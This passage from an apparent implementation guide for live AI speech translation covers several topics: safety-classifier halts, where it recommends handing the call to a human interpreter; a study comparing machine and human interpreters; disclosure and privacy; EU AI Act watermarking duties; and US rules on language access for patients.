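4. If translation hasn't returned after about 30 seconds, show it as unavailable and call a human interpreter.

### Sessions halted by safety classifiers

OpenAI runs classifiers, automatic checks for harmful content, on Realtime API sessions. It warns in its launch announcement that they can halt some conversations that break its content guidelines. This could cause trouble for an interpreter, who has to translate things people wouldn't want an assistant to say, such as a caller's word-for-word report of a threat or a witness's description of an assault. OpenAI doesn't say how often the classifiers stop legitimate translations or whether they treat quoted speech differently.

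The announcement also doesn't explain what the application receives when a session stops. People on the call would probably notice only that the translation has ended. The application should log the code of any `error` message and the last words of both transcripts, so that staff can tell a halt from a network fault. If a new session stops at the same point, further attempts are unlikely to help, and the call should go to a human interpreter, with a neutral notice that doesn't accuse the speaker.

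OpenAI's sample code sends a hashed user ID in the `OpenAI-Safety-Identifier` header. This presumably lets OpenAI tell different users' sessions apart, so a company with many callers should give each caller a separate ID.

A translator can also add an insult the speaker never used. Fora Soft notes that Meta built a check for this into its translation models. With OpenAI's model, a developer could search the translated text for offensive words with no match in the source transcript. The listener may already have heard the word, but the agent could at least apologise promptly.

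### How machine interpreters compare with people

Ding compared five commercial products, none of them GPT-Realtime-Translate, with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students. All translated from English into Chinese. The sources were a prepared speech by former British prime minister Rishi Sunak and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

Two experienced interpreters divided each passage into about 25 key messages and marked the errors. A major error distorted, contradicted or left out a key message, and five minor errors counted as one major:

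score = major errors + minor errors / 5

On one passage of the speech, the best system made five major errors and ten minor ones. Its score was 5 + 10/5 = 7.0, where lower is better.

| Passage | Best system's score | People it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Speech, part 1 | 7.0 | 22 of 26 |
| Speech, part 2 | 7.0 | 21 of 26 |
| Interview, part 1 | 14.4 | 3 of 26 |
| Interview, part 2 | 14.4 | 10 of 26 |

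The professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1 on the two interview passages. A support call is much more like an interview than a prepared speech, so a successful test on conference talks is weak evidence of how a system will handle customers.

The systems and people also made different kinds of errors. In the first part of the interview, the three strongest systems averaged 11 major distortions of meaning and 0.3 omitted key messages. Four people with similar total scores averaged about six major distortions and 5.5 omitted key messages. Listeners may notice a gap and ask about it, but a distorted sentence sounds complete, which is another reason to read important details back.

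Better microphones may help less with spontaneous speech. Speech recognition caused four of the best system's five major errors in the passage from a speech, but only 18% of its major errors in the interview. In the interview errors, the system had usually recognized the words correctly but misinterpreted how they related to each other.

The study has some weaknesses. Ding was one of the two raters and already knew some of the interpreters. The raters scored the machines' text, so the scores don't reflect delay or voice. Interpreters had help from speech recognition in half of the human performances, though the pattern held when those performances were excluded.

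Raw error counts can favour machines. Ding cites a comparison of English–Greek translation in which the human interpreter made 49 errors and the machine 28. Most of the human's errors were omissions, and the rates of major errors were similar, at 1.9 per 1,000 words for the human and 1.4 for the machine. The machine was a text translator working from written transcripts, so it did not face the problems of live speech.

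### Bringing in a human interpreter

A company should decide in advance which calls need a human interpreter. Calls involving medical consent, doses of medicine or legal statements are obvious cases, as is any call in which somebody asks for an interpreter or the same detail fails two read-backs.

When the interpreter joins, the application should close the translation sessions, or the model will translate the interpreter as well. The interpreter can use the transcript to catch up but should confirm the important facts again, since a translation error may have prompted the transfer. For planned, high-stakes events, Fora Soft points to services such as KUDO and Interprefy, which combine machine translation with human interpreters.

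### Disclosure and privacy

OpenAI requires developers to make clear to users they are dealing with AI, unless the context makes it obvious. The agent knows about the translator, but a customer who hears fluent German on a phone line may take the translator for a person. A recorded message at the start of the call can prevent this: "A computer is translating this call and may make mistakes. You can ask for a human interpreter at any time." The company should include the offer of an interpreter only if it can provide one.

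OpenAI's announcement says that the Realtime API supports EU data residency for applications based in the EU and that its enterprise privacy commitments apply, but gives no details about translation sessions. Before sending real calls, a company should get written answers on where OpenAI processes the audio, how long it stores that audio, and whether its staff can review sessions flagged by a classifier. The company should also test the translation endpoint on OpenAI's European service. It is responsible for the recordings and transcripts it keeps, and a notice about AI doesn't replace the privacy information that EU law requires.

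### The EU AI Act and translated voices

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market by then had a grace period to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what it means.

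Under the guidelines, the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI doesn't cover automated translation tools, but OpenAI's own disclosure rule still applies.

**Marking synthetic audio.** Providers must mark AI-generated audio so that software can detect it. The guidelines exempt translations of text, because they don't substantially change the meaning, but require marking for realistic speech in a specific person's voice. Their examples of exempt and covered content don't mention translated speech. Fora Soft treats a translated voice track as synthetic audio that needs marking, which is the safer reading, especially if the model's voice imitates the speaker.

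Live content that people hear once and nobody records may be exempt from marking, but only if marking isn't technically feasible and listeners know that AI produced the content. Many support lines record their calls, which would rule out the exemption. It is also hard to argue that marking isn't feasible when Google already watermarks its translated speech.

A company that builds a translation product under its own name is probably the provider, even though OpenAI supplies the model. It can rely on marking that OpenAI adds, but it must still show that the marking meets the law. OpenAI's announcement and translation guide don't mention a watermark, so the company should ask OpenAI whether there is one. Raw PCM audio arriving over a WebSocket has no room for a descriptive label, so without a watermark the company would have to add its own mark to the audio.

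**Labelling deepfakes.** Anyone who uses the system professionally must label deepfakes in a way that people can see or hear. This matters most for the video service that clones its presenters' voices, because a viewer could easily believe that a presenter really speaks French. The European Commission gives cloned podcast presenters as an example of a deepfake. A live programme should repeat the label for people who join late.

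Breaking these rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

### Patients in the United States

US health organisations covered by the federal rule *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR) must offer a qualified interpreter free of charge when a patient needs one, so they can't rely on GPT-Realtime-Translate alone. Patients may decline the interpreter, but an organisation can't require them to bring or pay for their own.

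The rule allows machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it when the text is critical or accuracy is essential. This permission doesn't cover live speech translation. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* reports that the US health department described machine translation as "text based" in a 2024 letter. A reviewer also can't check spoken words before the patient hears them.

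A qualified translator also has to review the model's translated transcript if a clinic saves it and gives it to a patient as instructions for taking medicine. Under the HHS letter, this review should happen "as soon as practicable", according to *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. For a dosage, it makes sense to do the review before the patient leaves.

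These requirements come from the text in force on 20 July 2026. The health department has since changed a related civil rights rule on policies that harm a group without openly singling it out (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A clinic should ask a lawyer whether the interpreter requirement still applies, and keep offering interpreters in the meantime.
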